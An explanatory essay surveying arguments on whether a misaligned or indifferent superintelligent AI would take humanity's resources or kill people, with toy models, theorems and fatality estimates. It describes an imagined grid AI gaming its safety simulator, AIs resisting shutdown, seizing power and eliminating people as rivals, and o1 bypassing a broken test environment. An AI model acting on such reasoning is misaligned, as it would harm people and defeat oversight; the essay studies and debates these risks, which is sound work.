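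In 2014 Stuart Russell remarked that a system optimising some variables will often push the variables left out of its objective to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Suppose a delivery firm's software plans each driver's day to fit in as many parcels as possible, and its objective doesn't include lunch. Time spent on lunch is time not spent delivering, so the best schedule has no lunch break. The objective also leaves out the colour of the van, but changing the colour wouldn't get more parcels delivered, so it stays the same. A neglected variable goes to an extreme when it competes with something the system is maximising, which is why Russell's claim holds often rather than always.

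Suppose there are 100 units of some resource, such as energy. An AI gives x units to its own project and leaves h units for human needs, so x + h = 100.

If the AI maximises √x, it takes everything, and h = 0. Because of the square root, each extra unit helps the project less than the one before. The first unit adds 1 to the score, and the hundredth adds only 0.05. The AI still takes the last few units, because each one raises its score slightly and leaving them adds nothing.

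Now suppose that the AI cares about people a little and maximises √x + w√h, where x is the project's share of the resources, h is people's share, and w is the weight the AI gives to people's needs. At the best division, a little more would raise the score equally on either side, so 1/(2√x) = w/(2√h), which gives h = w²x. If w is 0.1, people get about 1 of the 100 units. Giving them the first unit adds 0.1 to their part of the score and lowers the project's part by 0.05, so the AI does it. A second unit would add only 0.04 and lower the project's part by another 0.05, so the AI stops. Because h depends on the square of the weight, a weight of one tenth gets people only about a hundredth of the resources.

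The result is very different if the AI maximises x + wh, so that neither side has diminishing returns. With w at 0.99, moving a unit from people to the project always raises the total by 0.01, so the AI moves all 100.

| Weight on human needs (w) | Left for people under √x + w√h | Left for people under x + wh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 50.5 | 100 |

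How much an AI cares about people therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it leaves them anything. An AI that cares about them 99 per cent as much as about its project can leave them nothing, while one that cares a tenth as much leaves them something, because its score gives so much weight to the first small amounts people receive. Whether one unit in a hundred would keep anyone alive depends on how much the hundred units amount to.

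The example also makes things easy for the AI by assuming that it takes resources free of charge and without resistance, and that when it does care about people, h correctly measures what they need.

### Goals that leave something out

These formulas are only examples, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved something similar for a very wide class of formulas in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so the robot can raise one by lowering another. The robot keeps improving its score forever.

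A short proof shows that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the robot's goal will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose a missing feature were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person is bound to lose: however bad an outcome one names, the robot will eventually produce something at least as bad. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one neglected feature must be able to fall low enough to produce an outcome that bad.

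They give the example of a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety, and the well-being of the community. The software's goal includes only revenue and quality. The site's true value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for variety and well-being, a total of 16. As the software shifts resources, all four scores reach 5, a total of 20. But it continues until revenue and quality are at about 7.1 and the others are at 0, when the total is about 14. A worse optimiser that got stuck halfway would have served the site's owners better, but anyone judging the software by its early results would have wanted it to continue.

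The theorem assumes that the robot never stops, that nobody changes its goal, and that every gain eventually requires giving up something else. It doesn't establish whether designers would leave out human survival. If they include survival but forget something else, the robot will sacrifice what they forgot.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the bad result. The robot could hold every neglected feature at its present level, though it would first need to know what those features were. Or the person could revise the goal at regular intervals. They prove that regular revision brings steady improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing, works slowly enough between revisions, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. The improvement continues at least until the person values the things competing for a place in the goal about equally. This supports LeCun's expectation that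 designers would correct bad goals as they noticed them.

Omohundro's argument gives a reason to doubt that a very capable machine would allow such corrections, but philosophers dispute this part of it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality (skill at choosing means to one's ends) doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

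*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to Hawking's wording. It studies AIs with a fixed goal that concerns only outcomes, and attributes the danger to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". A robot with a randomly wired brain falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. The paper also describes an imaginary AI that manages an electricity grid, with the goals of reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Someone could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

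Their theorem gives a minimum for how much designers must tell such an AI about what they value, measured in bits (answers to yes-or-no questions). The minimum is the product of two numbers. One grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary goal would produce. The other grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, because a single good future that designers describe will probably be out of reach, and they will need to list many alternatives.

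How alarming this is depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose safety requires a score of 0.5, an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001 (including an allowance for variation), and any given outcome has at most one chance in a billion of being achievable. The formula then gives a minimum of about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Large language models learn from far more text than that, but most of it isn't about what people value. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, which is more data than anyone could supply.

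They also assume that learning the value of one outcome tells the AI nothing about any other. But a child who learns on Monday not to hit her brother doesn't need another lesson on Tuesday. A second version of the theorem lets the AI generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that the amount needed would still be enormous, but that depends on how large the groups are and how much they have in common.

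They propose limiting the AI's abilities. They prove that if the AI doesn't optimise too hard, even a goal containing very little information can lead to a better result than having no AI, as in the website example when optimisation stops at 20.

### Regions the AI has no interest in

In these models, designers leave something out of a goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead start with the hope that an indifferent AI would pursue its goals elsewhere. They divide the universe into regions, one of which contains people. The AI uses its own standards to score each region, then chooses the plan with the highest total score.

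They then define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that replaces everything it uses and produces something extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than went into making it. If an indifferent AI can get a cheap lunch from the region where people live, without disturbing its best plan for other regions, taking it doesn't lower the AI's score. If the proceeds would let the AI do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans involve taking resources from people. The same is true of an AI that cares somewhat about the region where people live, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. For example, the builder values the warren at £500 but digs it up to avoid a £5,000 detour.

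They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to get one unit of energy, and spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the people's region reads 1010, and the AI cares only about another region that reads 0000. If it leaves the people alone, it has to destroy two of its own digits to turn the other two into 1s. If it destroys the people's four digits instead, it can turn all four of its own into 1s.

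An AI that cares a lot about the people's region also changes it. It turns 1010 into 1111, which doesn't help people who liked 1010. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are complicated enough that an AI with simpler ones would treat us in much the same way.

The AI in this model always finds the best plan, so it has to know more or less everything that matters. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" acknowledges that the model can't be used to predict when a more limited machine would begin to behave like this, and that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. But the model provides a reply to critics who expect AIs to be peaceful because trade is profitable. The AI trades with people as long as trading gets it more than taking would, and a sufficiently powerful AI might do better by taking.

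### Who sets the weight

Thorstad agrees that the theorems are unsurprising. He says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning, so we already knew what would happen if an AI cared nothing for people. This hardly counts against the atoms sentence, since Yudkowsky was describing an AI of that kind, but anyone who wants to show that AIs in general are dangerous also has to explain why they would care so little.

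More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He thinks an argument for catastrophe must show that AIs would want power so much, and be so unconcerned about the consequences, that they would disempower humanity to get it. In the toy universe somebody, presumably the designers, has to choose the weight on the people's region, and he says they could easily make it large.

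The region that went from 1010 to 1111 partly answers this. Giving people's welfare a large weight helps only if the AI measures their welfare correctly. Thorstad replies that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no detailed argument for their claim that human preferences are too complicated to capture in such a measure. Thorstad adds that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. An AI might understand what people would object to, but it would also have to act on that understanding, as in Pinker's example of the flooded town. Thorstad accepts this distinction between understanding and acting, but wants an argument that AIs would lack the motivation to act.

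He suggests some simple fixes that the theorems don't rule out. For example, the AI could estimate the probability that people would judge a plan not to be catastrophic, and multiply the plan's value by that probability or by its square. Suppose a harmless plan is worth 5 and is certain to pass, while a catastrophic one is worth 1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of passing. Multiplying by the probability gives the catastrophic plan a value of 10, so the AI chooses it. Squaring the probability lowers that to 0.1, so the AI chooses the harmless plan. But a catastrophic plan worth a million would still score 100, and the AI would choose it.

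He also suggests telling the AI to ignore any plan whose probability is too low, however much the plan is worth. But the AI has to estimate that probability, and if it searches through enough plans, it will tend to find some that pass only because it overestimated their probability, much as the grid AI found a way to pass its simulations.

Thorstad has a cleverer objection to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which people use to argue that AIs will resist shutdown. In the theorem, shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere, while an AI that stays on can still reach many others, so most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour staying on. Thorstad adds a "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of states that the AI can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most shuffles favour Dreamland. If a clever AI would see that Dreamland's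 states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. If it wouldn't, engineers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, since the AIs would go there and stay.

### Whether the AI could take the resources

When Yudkowsky listed four claims and asked Bryan Caplan which he denied, Caplan agreed with the one about paperclips and atoms, the part of the argument that many people find strangest. He also agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He rejected the claim that an AI might plausibly gain ability very fast or get far ahead of everyone else, and said that the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about it. In March 2016, Caplan wrote that he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive in ten years' time.

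Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up. But a technology can improve quickly without any one machine becoming far more capable than the rest of the world, so this doesn't settle the matter. The argument also doesn't strictly require a sudden jump. An AI that took thirty years to become powerful enough could do the same damage, but people would have that time to notice its goal and change it.

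Caplan also called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because no species is automatically nice, including ours. But selfish people mostly can't take everything they want, because others about as strong would stop them. The comparison with humans is reassuring only if AIs face similar limits, which is the point in dispute.

Caplan thought there was a real chance of dangerously unpleasant AIs, but only because governments would build them on purpose, and he found these no more frightening than the unpleasant governments we already have. A reader pointed out that this fits badly with his answer of "Agree", because if a paperclip maximiser would kill people for their atoms, somebody could build a dangerous AI without meaning to. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan thought such a machine would be harmless even if it were cleverer than us, or just didn't expect machines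 to get that clever. Judging by his other answers, it was mainly the latter.

### Useful to have, costly to get

*Instrumental Divergence* quotes the atoms sentence and then disputes the premise about resources. Gallow says Bostrom conflates the claim that something would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or repurposing your atoms would be irrational, because that would delay the milk.

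Suppose the AI gives people no weight, but each of the hundred units it takes lowers its score by 0.1. It now maximises √x − 0.1x, so it takes 25 units and leaves 75. If the penalty falls to 0.05 or less per unit, it takes all hundred.

People have told Gallow that a superintelligence would find such costs low. He replies that a cost is just something one doesn't want, so the claim assumes something about the AI's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. He has a point, since an AI might simply dislike digging. But whatever its goal, an AI that needs energy to pursue it loses something by spending energy to get more. A more capable machine would presumably waste less.

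To test the thesis, he imagines a superintelligence whose desires come at random from all possible desires. These can include desires about its own actions, so it might prefer calculating the digits of π to stopping to rearrange humanity. He proves that, for any two options in a one-off choice, such an AI is as likely to prefer one as the other. But he also finds that it is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later.

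The bias towards later choices can be strong. Suppose the AI can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for nine others that arrive one at a time. Today's prize has only one chance in ten of being its favourite, so it will probably wait. Gallow says this bias is not a desire to survive. It would favour Russian roulette over playing safe if each round the AI survived brought another choice and playing safe ended the game. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different objection. He argues that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts can support the conclusions about danger.

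Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are picked at random, though nobody builds AIs that way. He suspects that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. This doesn't necessarily help his case, because companies pay for results, and most results worth paying for take energy, materials or computers. The milk example works because the job is small and urgent, whereas an AI that had to supply a whole country with milk for fifty years would have more use for land.

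In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and Thorstad and defends part of the thesis. He considers an AI that cares about final outcomes and maximises its expected score, and argues that power, in several precise senses, is useful to such an AI for most goals. But we often can't predict from this what the AI will do, because we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. If one option would let it choose later between A and B, and another between C and D, neither gives it more power, and we would have to know its goal to predict its choice. But if an option would let the AI bring about any outcome at all, that option is at least as good as any other, whatever the AI wants. Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

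If he is right, the AI's power determines whether it can take what people need and also affects whether it has a reason to try. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2006 story can rearrange the solar system unopposed, so almost any goal would give it a reason to take those things. An AI that people could resist would have to spend effort and resources on everything it took from them, and for many goals the gain would be too small to justify that.

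## Whether an indifferent AI would spare people

An AI that could take anything might still have little use for what people have. People live only in a thin layer on the surface of one small planet in the solar system. Those who hear the argument for the first time often ask why the AI would not leave humanity alone and mine asteroids instead.

### Four hundred million tonnes

Read literally, the atoms sentence concerns a very small amount of material. There are about eight billion people. If they weigh 50 kg each on average, children included, then together they weigh

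8 × 10⁹ × 50 kg = 4 × 10¹¹ kg,

or 400 million tonnes. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, so people make up about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it, or one part in 15 trillion. If the Earth were a 40-tonne lorry, everyone on it would weigh about three micrograms, roughly as much as a speck of dust.

The atoms in human bodies aren't unusual either. Carbon makes up about 18 per cent of a body, or 72 million tonnes for all of humanity, and coal miners dig up more carbon than that every week. People would also be a poor source of energy. If burning one body releases about 500 megajoules, burning everybody would release as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 23 seconds.

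The danger is that an indifferent AI would take the land, air and energy that people need to live. Their bodies are a trivial resource, so it probably wouldn't kill them mainly for their atoms.

Sunlight is the largest of these resources, and even there the Earth's share is tiny. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r = 6.4 × 10⁶ m at a distance d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ m, so the fraction of the Sun's light that hits it is

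πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The rest goes past. An AI with collectors all round the Sun could let the Earth keep its light and hardly notice the loss. An AI that was still confined to the Earth's surface would be in a different position, because the only land and sunlight within its reach would be the land and sunlight that people were already using.

Matter is also more plentiful elsewhere. *On eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth. This makes it even less likely that an AI would need human bodies, but people would not survive if an AI dismantled the Sun.

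### Fuel, side effects and rivals

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* for people who ask about the asteroids. He considers only an AI that is completely indifferent to people and all other sentient life. In the comments, he repeatedly reminded readers, the third time "with some exasperation", that whether a real AI would be so indifferent is a separate question. He quotes the atoms sentence near the top, but most of his reasons for thinking such an AI would kill people have little to do with atoms.

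He begins with the energy in plants and animals. He recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. A rough calculation for land gives a similar figure. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules, or eight or nine days' sunshine on the world's land. That energy could be useful to an AI that was in a hurry and had only the Earth to work with. But the Sun gives off that much in about a twenty-thousandth of a second, so an AI that had already surrounded the Sun would gain almost nothing.

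Soares replies that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the forests, and that the forests are worth burning as long as they yield more energy than it takes to burn them. The builder who digs up a warren to save £1 reasons in the same way, and this reasoning is sound if the AI gives living things a weight of exactly zero.

People could also die as a side effect. If the AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all the Sun's light, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented at length on Soares's post, thinks the by-products of rapid industry would ruin the climate first, and finds this much easier to believe. Waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. If an AI ran on nuclear power and doubled this figure every year, after 13 years it would release nearly as much heat as the Earth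 receives in sunlight. The planet would be too hot to live on before then.

Soares's remaining reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. He doesn't think humanity alone would stand a chance against the AI, but the next AI might. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring clever people forever while they try to evade surveillance. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person with not much more energy than that person uses.

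An AI that acted for this reason would be people's opponent, though it need not hate them. Neither of the two sentences mentions this possibility. Yudkowsky's AI could use people's atoms, and the ants in Hawking's valley are no threat to the dam. The difference affects whether people could survive by getting out of the way. The builder has no reason to follow rabbits into the next field, but people who fled to another continent, or to Mars, could still build a rival there, so the AI would have to go after them.

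### Ants that could read a notice

An AI might keep people because they were useful to it. The stock reply is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks, chasing other insects off crops, or looking for smoke inside a wall. Grace therefore rejects the usual explanation for why humans don't trade with them, which is that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything worth buying.

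She estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 a day to tempt the ants away from foraging. To estimate how much they could clear, she considers how meat ants strip a carcass. If a colony takes three weeks to clear a 1.5 kg bandicoot, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than her estimate of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

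Her explanation is that people can't tell the ants what they want or promise to pay for it, and the ants may not remember a bargain made five minutes earlier. But an AI could talk to people, and even a very simple message would be valuable. If ants could understand "leave the house and there will be honey in the garden", householders wouldn't have to bother killing them.

This weakens the anthill example somewhat. If the ants could read, the engineer could put up a notice a month before the flood, and the ants would move. An engineer who cared nothing for ants might prefer to warn them if live ants would otherwise get into the turbines. But the notice helps only if the ants have another valley to go to, and an AI that wanted the whole planet would have nowhere to send people.

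Grace accepts that the comparison also fails in a way that is worse for people. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas an AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. She adds that this may not happen as soon as the AI becomes very powerful, and that people may have niche uses for a while. AI now depends on people to run the power stations and make the chips, which gives it a strong reason to keep them alive until it has robots that can do the work.

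Some economists' arguments suggest that trade would continue even then. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, according to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), works through an example with hot dogs and buns to show that he accepts the law. But he points out that it assumes both sides continue to exist, and doesn't guarantee that a worker's output will be worth more than the cost of keeping the worker alive.

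Suppose a horse eats £10 worth of hay a day, and cheap lorries reduce the value of its work to £8 a day. The horse is still useful, but its owner would be £2 a day better off selling the hay and not keeping the horse. Yudkowsky observes that real horses went to the glue factory. He also mentions the Europeans who reached the Americas. They could talk to the people living there and traded with them, but often gained more by taking their land. So being able to talk surely helps, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

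### Horses that people like

There are still plenty of horses, and people also protect pandas, rare orchids and many frogs that have never made anyone money. Soares argues that horses outlived their economic use because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that cared about people in that way would spare them, but the example gives no reason to expect an indifferent AI to do so, since the people who look after horses aren't indifferent to them.

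An AI that liked people could also endanger them. People like dogs, and over many generations they have bred wolves into pugs. Soares suspects that an AI with some slight fondness for "something kinda like humans" would replace existing humans with a version more to its taste, which he counts as killing them. In a chapter that asks what it would mean for humans to be aligned with ants, Conitzer imagines humans who do nothing but help ants with their immediate tasks. These humans never develop a theory of infectious disease, so they have no idea what to do when a bad disease strikes. They would need a wider understanding of the world to be much use to the ants.

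### What it would cost to care

Christiano complained that Soares had argued without numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or perhaps one in a trillion. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to expand more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. He thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

A month's delay matters so little because the AI would have so long to use what it gained. Distant galaxies gradually move out of reach as the universe expands, so starting later does mean reaching fewer of them. But if everything the AI could reach slipped away steadily over ten billion years, it would lose one part in 120 billion by waiting a month.

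Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He distinguishes between preserving the Earth, keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecks the planet, and keeping them only as "uploads", copies of their minds running on computers.

| What the AI would give up | Share |
|---|---|
| The matter in human bodies | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Earth's mass |
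| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| The energy that human bodies run on | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Growth fast enough to ruin the Earth | Probably less than 10⁻⁹ of all it could ever reach |
| Growth fast enough to prevent even uploading | Perhaps 10⁻¹² of all it could ever reach |

The figure for human bodies comes from Yudkowsky's estimate that a person runs on 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. It leaves out the inefficiency of farming. If crops turned 1 per cent of the light that fell on them into food, people would need a hundred times as much power, which is still only about a two-thousandth of the sunlight that hits the Earth.

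Christiano argues that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for doing so would outweigh what it could gain by not sparing them. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also thinks there are many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it, since its preferences would probably be muddled and it would have dealt with people from the start. But an AI could instead have a slight preference against having people around, in which case it would get rid of them.

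Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight can look like a reply to this. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he could easily afford it. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases, far fewer than the number of things he could buy.

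Yudkowsky was answering people who think that the size of the solar system alone makes everyone safe, whatever the AI wants, and he is right that it doesn't. Christiano, however, expects the AI to spare people because it might want to. He relies on the fact that this would take few of its resources only to show that a weak desire would be enough. Yudkowsky agrees that it would take few resources, but compares the AI to Arnault, who could buy a $77 biscuit "if he wanted to". His argument depends almost entirely on that condition, so the two disagree about whether the AI would want to spare people. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

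The comparison with Arnault also assumes that the AI would seek all the sunlight, when a few gigawatts might be enough for it. Yudkowsky's short answer is that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found an unintended way to start it and make it output the secret file. This is good evidence that training a model to solve hard problems makes it persistent. It is weaker evidence that the model would seek unlimited resources, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that o1 went on seizing computers once it had the file.

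### Peaches and apples

An AI that cares slightly about people may not give them even a small share of its resources. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a galaxy of about a hundred billion stars, and an AI that mildly preferred a living Earth might prefer the galaxy much more. The earlier example, in which an AI cares 99 per cent as much about people as about its project and still leaves them nothing, works the same way.

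Another reader tried to show how large the sacrifice would be. He assumed that each living person needs 100 times their own weight in supporting matter, and that an ideal computer could perform 10³⁵ operations a second for every kilogram. Keeping one person alive for one second would then use matter that could do about as much computing as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. This doesn't change the proportion of its resources the AI would give up, because the rest of its matter could also do correspondingly more computing.

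Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He thinks people often care in this way. He doubts that humans would kill aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet just to turn the planet into computers, even if the computers would be more useful. Critics in the thread replied that this kind of respect for others is a narrow target, and that an AI trained to get results might care only about how much of what it wanted existed in the end. Such an AI would have no reason to make an exception for people who were there first.

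### When slight concern is not enough

Suppose that v is the largest share of its resources that an AI would give up to keep people alive. It spares them if

v > d + t,

where d is the share it loses by slowing down enough to keep them alive, and t is the share it expects to lose because people, if they live, might get in its way. With v at zero, any cost at all is fatal, and this is the case Soares wrote about. With v at one millionth and d at one billionth, the AI spares people easily as long as they are no threat. But if leaving them alive adds one chance in 10,000 that it will lose everything, t is a hundred times v, and the AI will kill them unless it can find a cheaper way to make them harmless.

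An AI's power therefore has two opposite effects on whether it would spare people. An AI with nearly absolute power has a reason to take what people need, as Tarsney argued, but it has little to fear from them. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself safe from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI only slightly more capable than all of humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a rival AI. One of Greenblatt's readers thought such an AI would probably release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people.

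Greenblatt was less sure. He noted that coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that killing people while gradually gaining control might only provoke resistance to the AI. His critics answered that coup leaders want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, and an AI may want neither.

Competition between AIs could change the calculation even more. A lone AI would lose almost nothing by delaying a month, but if two AIs were at war, the slower one might lose half of everything, which would raise d from a billionth to a half. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects one AI to get ahead so quickly that any fight over resources would be short. An AI that valued this year's results far above next year's would also lose a lot by waiting, though Greenblatt points out that such an AI would have less reason to take over.

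### How many would die

Greenblatt tries to combine these possibilities in an estimate of how many people would die if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that there is about a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

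| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of very many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't already killed everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

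To get the figures for industry, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive might be their own, or they might expect a reward from someone else, such as aliens they met later. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AIs are competing or impatient, or never get round to something that matters so little to them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people from the factories. He also allows for the chance that the AIs care about people much more than slightly, which lowers the danger further.

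John Clark Levin doubts that an AI would kill about half of humanity and stop (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, 2026). He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight desperately, which would give an AI that had been willing to let them live a reason to exterminate them. People would either beat it early or lose everything. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He puts the chance that superintelligence leads to extinction, or to a handful of survivors in something like a zoo, at 29 per cent. He gives 63 per cent to it killing fewer than one person in a hundred, and only 8 per cent to anything in between. These figures imply that if an AI does take over, about 89 per cent of people die.

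Levin's point about resistance is good because it shows how people an AI harmed only as a side effect could become its opponents. The airliner analogy is less convincing, because nobody on a crashing plane decides how many passengers will survive, whereas an AI that wanted to spare a million people presumably could.

The research leaders of MIRI, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, are much more pessimistic and put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Their disagreement with Greenblatt is larger than the difference between the two figures, because his 25 per cent assumes that a takeover has already happened, while theirs has to include the chance that it never does.

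Greenblatt doesn't think anyone should act very differently depending on whether a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths of it, since either would be a disaster. One of Soares's readers disagreed about how much the difference matters to the public. Most people, he wrote, care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die if that isn't true.

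Most of the disagreement is over Greenblatt's 85 per cent estimate of the chance that AIs would care about people at least a little. One reader accepted the general shape of his argument but could not put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. The reader put the chance that AIs would pick up the right kind of concern from training at only about 1 per cent, because if training had worked that well, there would have been no takeover. In reply to a similar doubt, Greenblatt said that humans have some respect for weaker creatures, although evolution was not directed at producing it. If 12 per cent replaces 85 in his calculation, the chance that a small motive saves people from the factories falls from about 70 per cent to about 10.

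## Human malice, machine error and hostile-sounding models

The argument so far has mostly concerned a superintelligence, not yet built, that pursues its goal with great skill and no regard for people. AI already harms people in more ordinary ways, when criminals use it against them and when it makes mistakes. Some models have also produced statements about humanity that sound very much like hatred, which neither Yudkowsky nor Hawking predicted.

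### People who mean harm

Hawking seemed to rank malice as a lesser danger of AI when he called competence "the real risk". People harmed by malicious uses of AI might disagree, such as a pensioner who has lost her savings to a fraudster using a cloned voice.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, divides the dangers differently, into three categories, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Malicious use is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are cases where a system fails or goes beyond its intended limits. Systemic risks are wider harms to society from the spread of AI. Hawking's danger, an AI that nobody can control, counts as a malfunction, as does a program inventing facts or writing faulty code. The experts had good evidence that criminals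 were already using AI for fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet escape human control.

Some people inside the AI companies were much more worried by September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, replied that people should worry more about other people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill them. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value human existence. If he is wrong, he thinks people could fight back with equally powerful AIs on their side.

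Franzen believes that intelligence brings concern for humanity, which is the mistake the atoms sentence corrects. Even Pinker, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, rejects this belief. The hope of fighting back assumes that somebody has already aligned a very powerful AI. But Franzen's point about human malice doesn't depend on that belief or that hope. People have always wanted to hurt one another, so we can expect them to use AI for it without any theory of machine goals.

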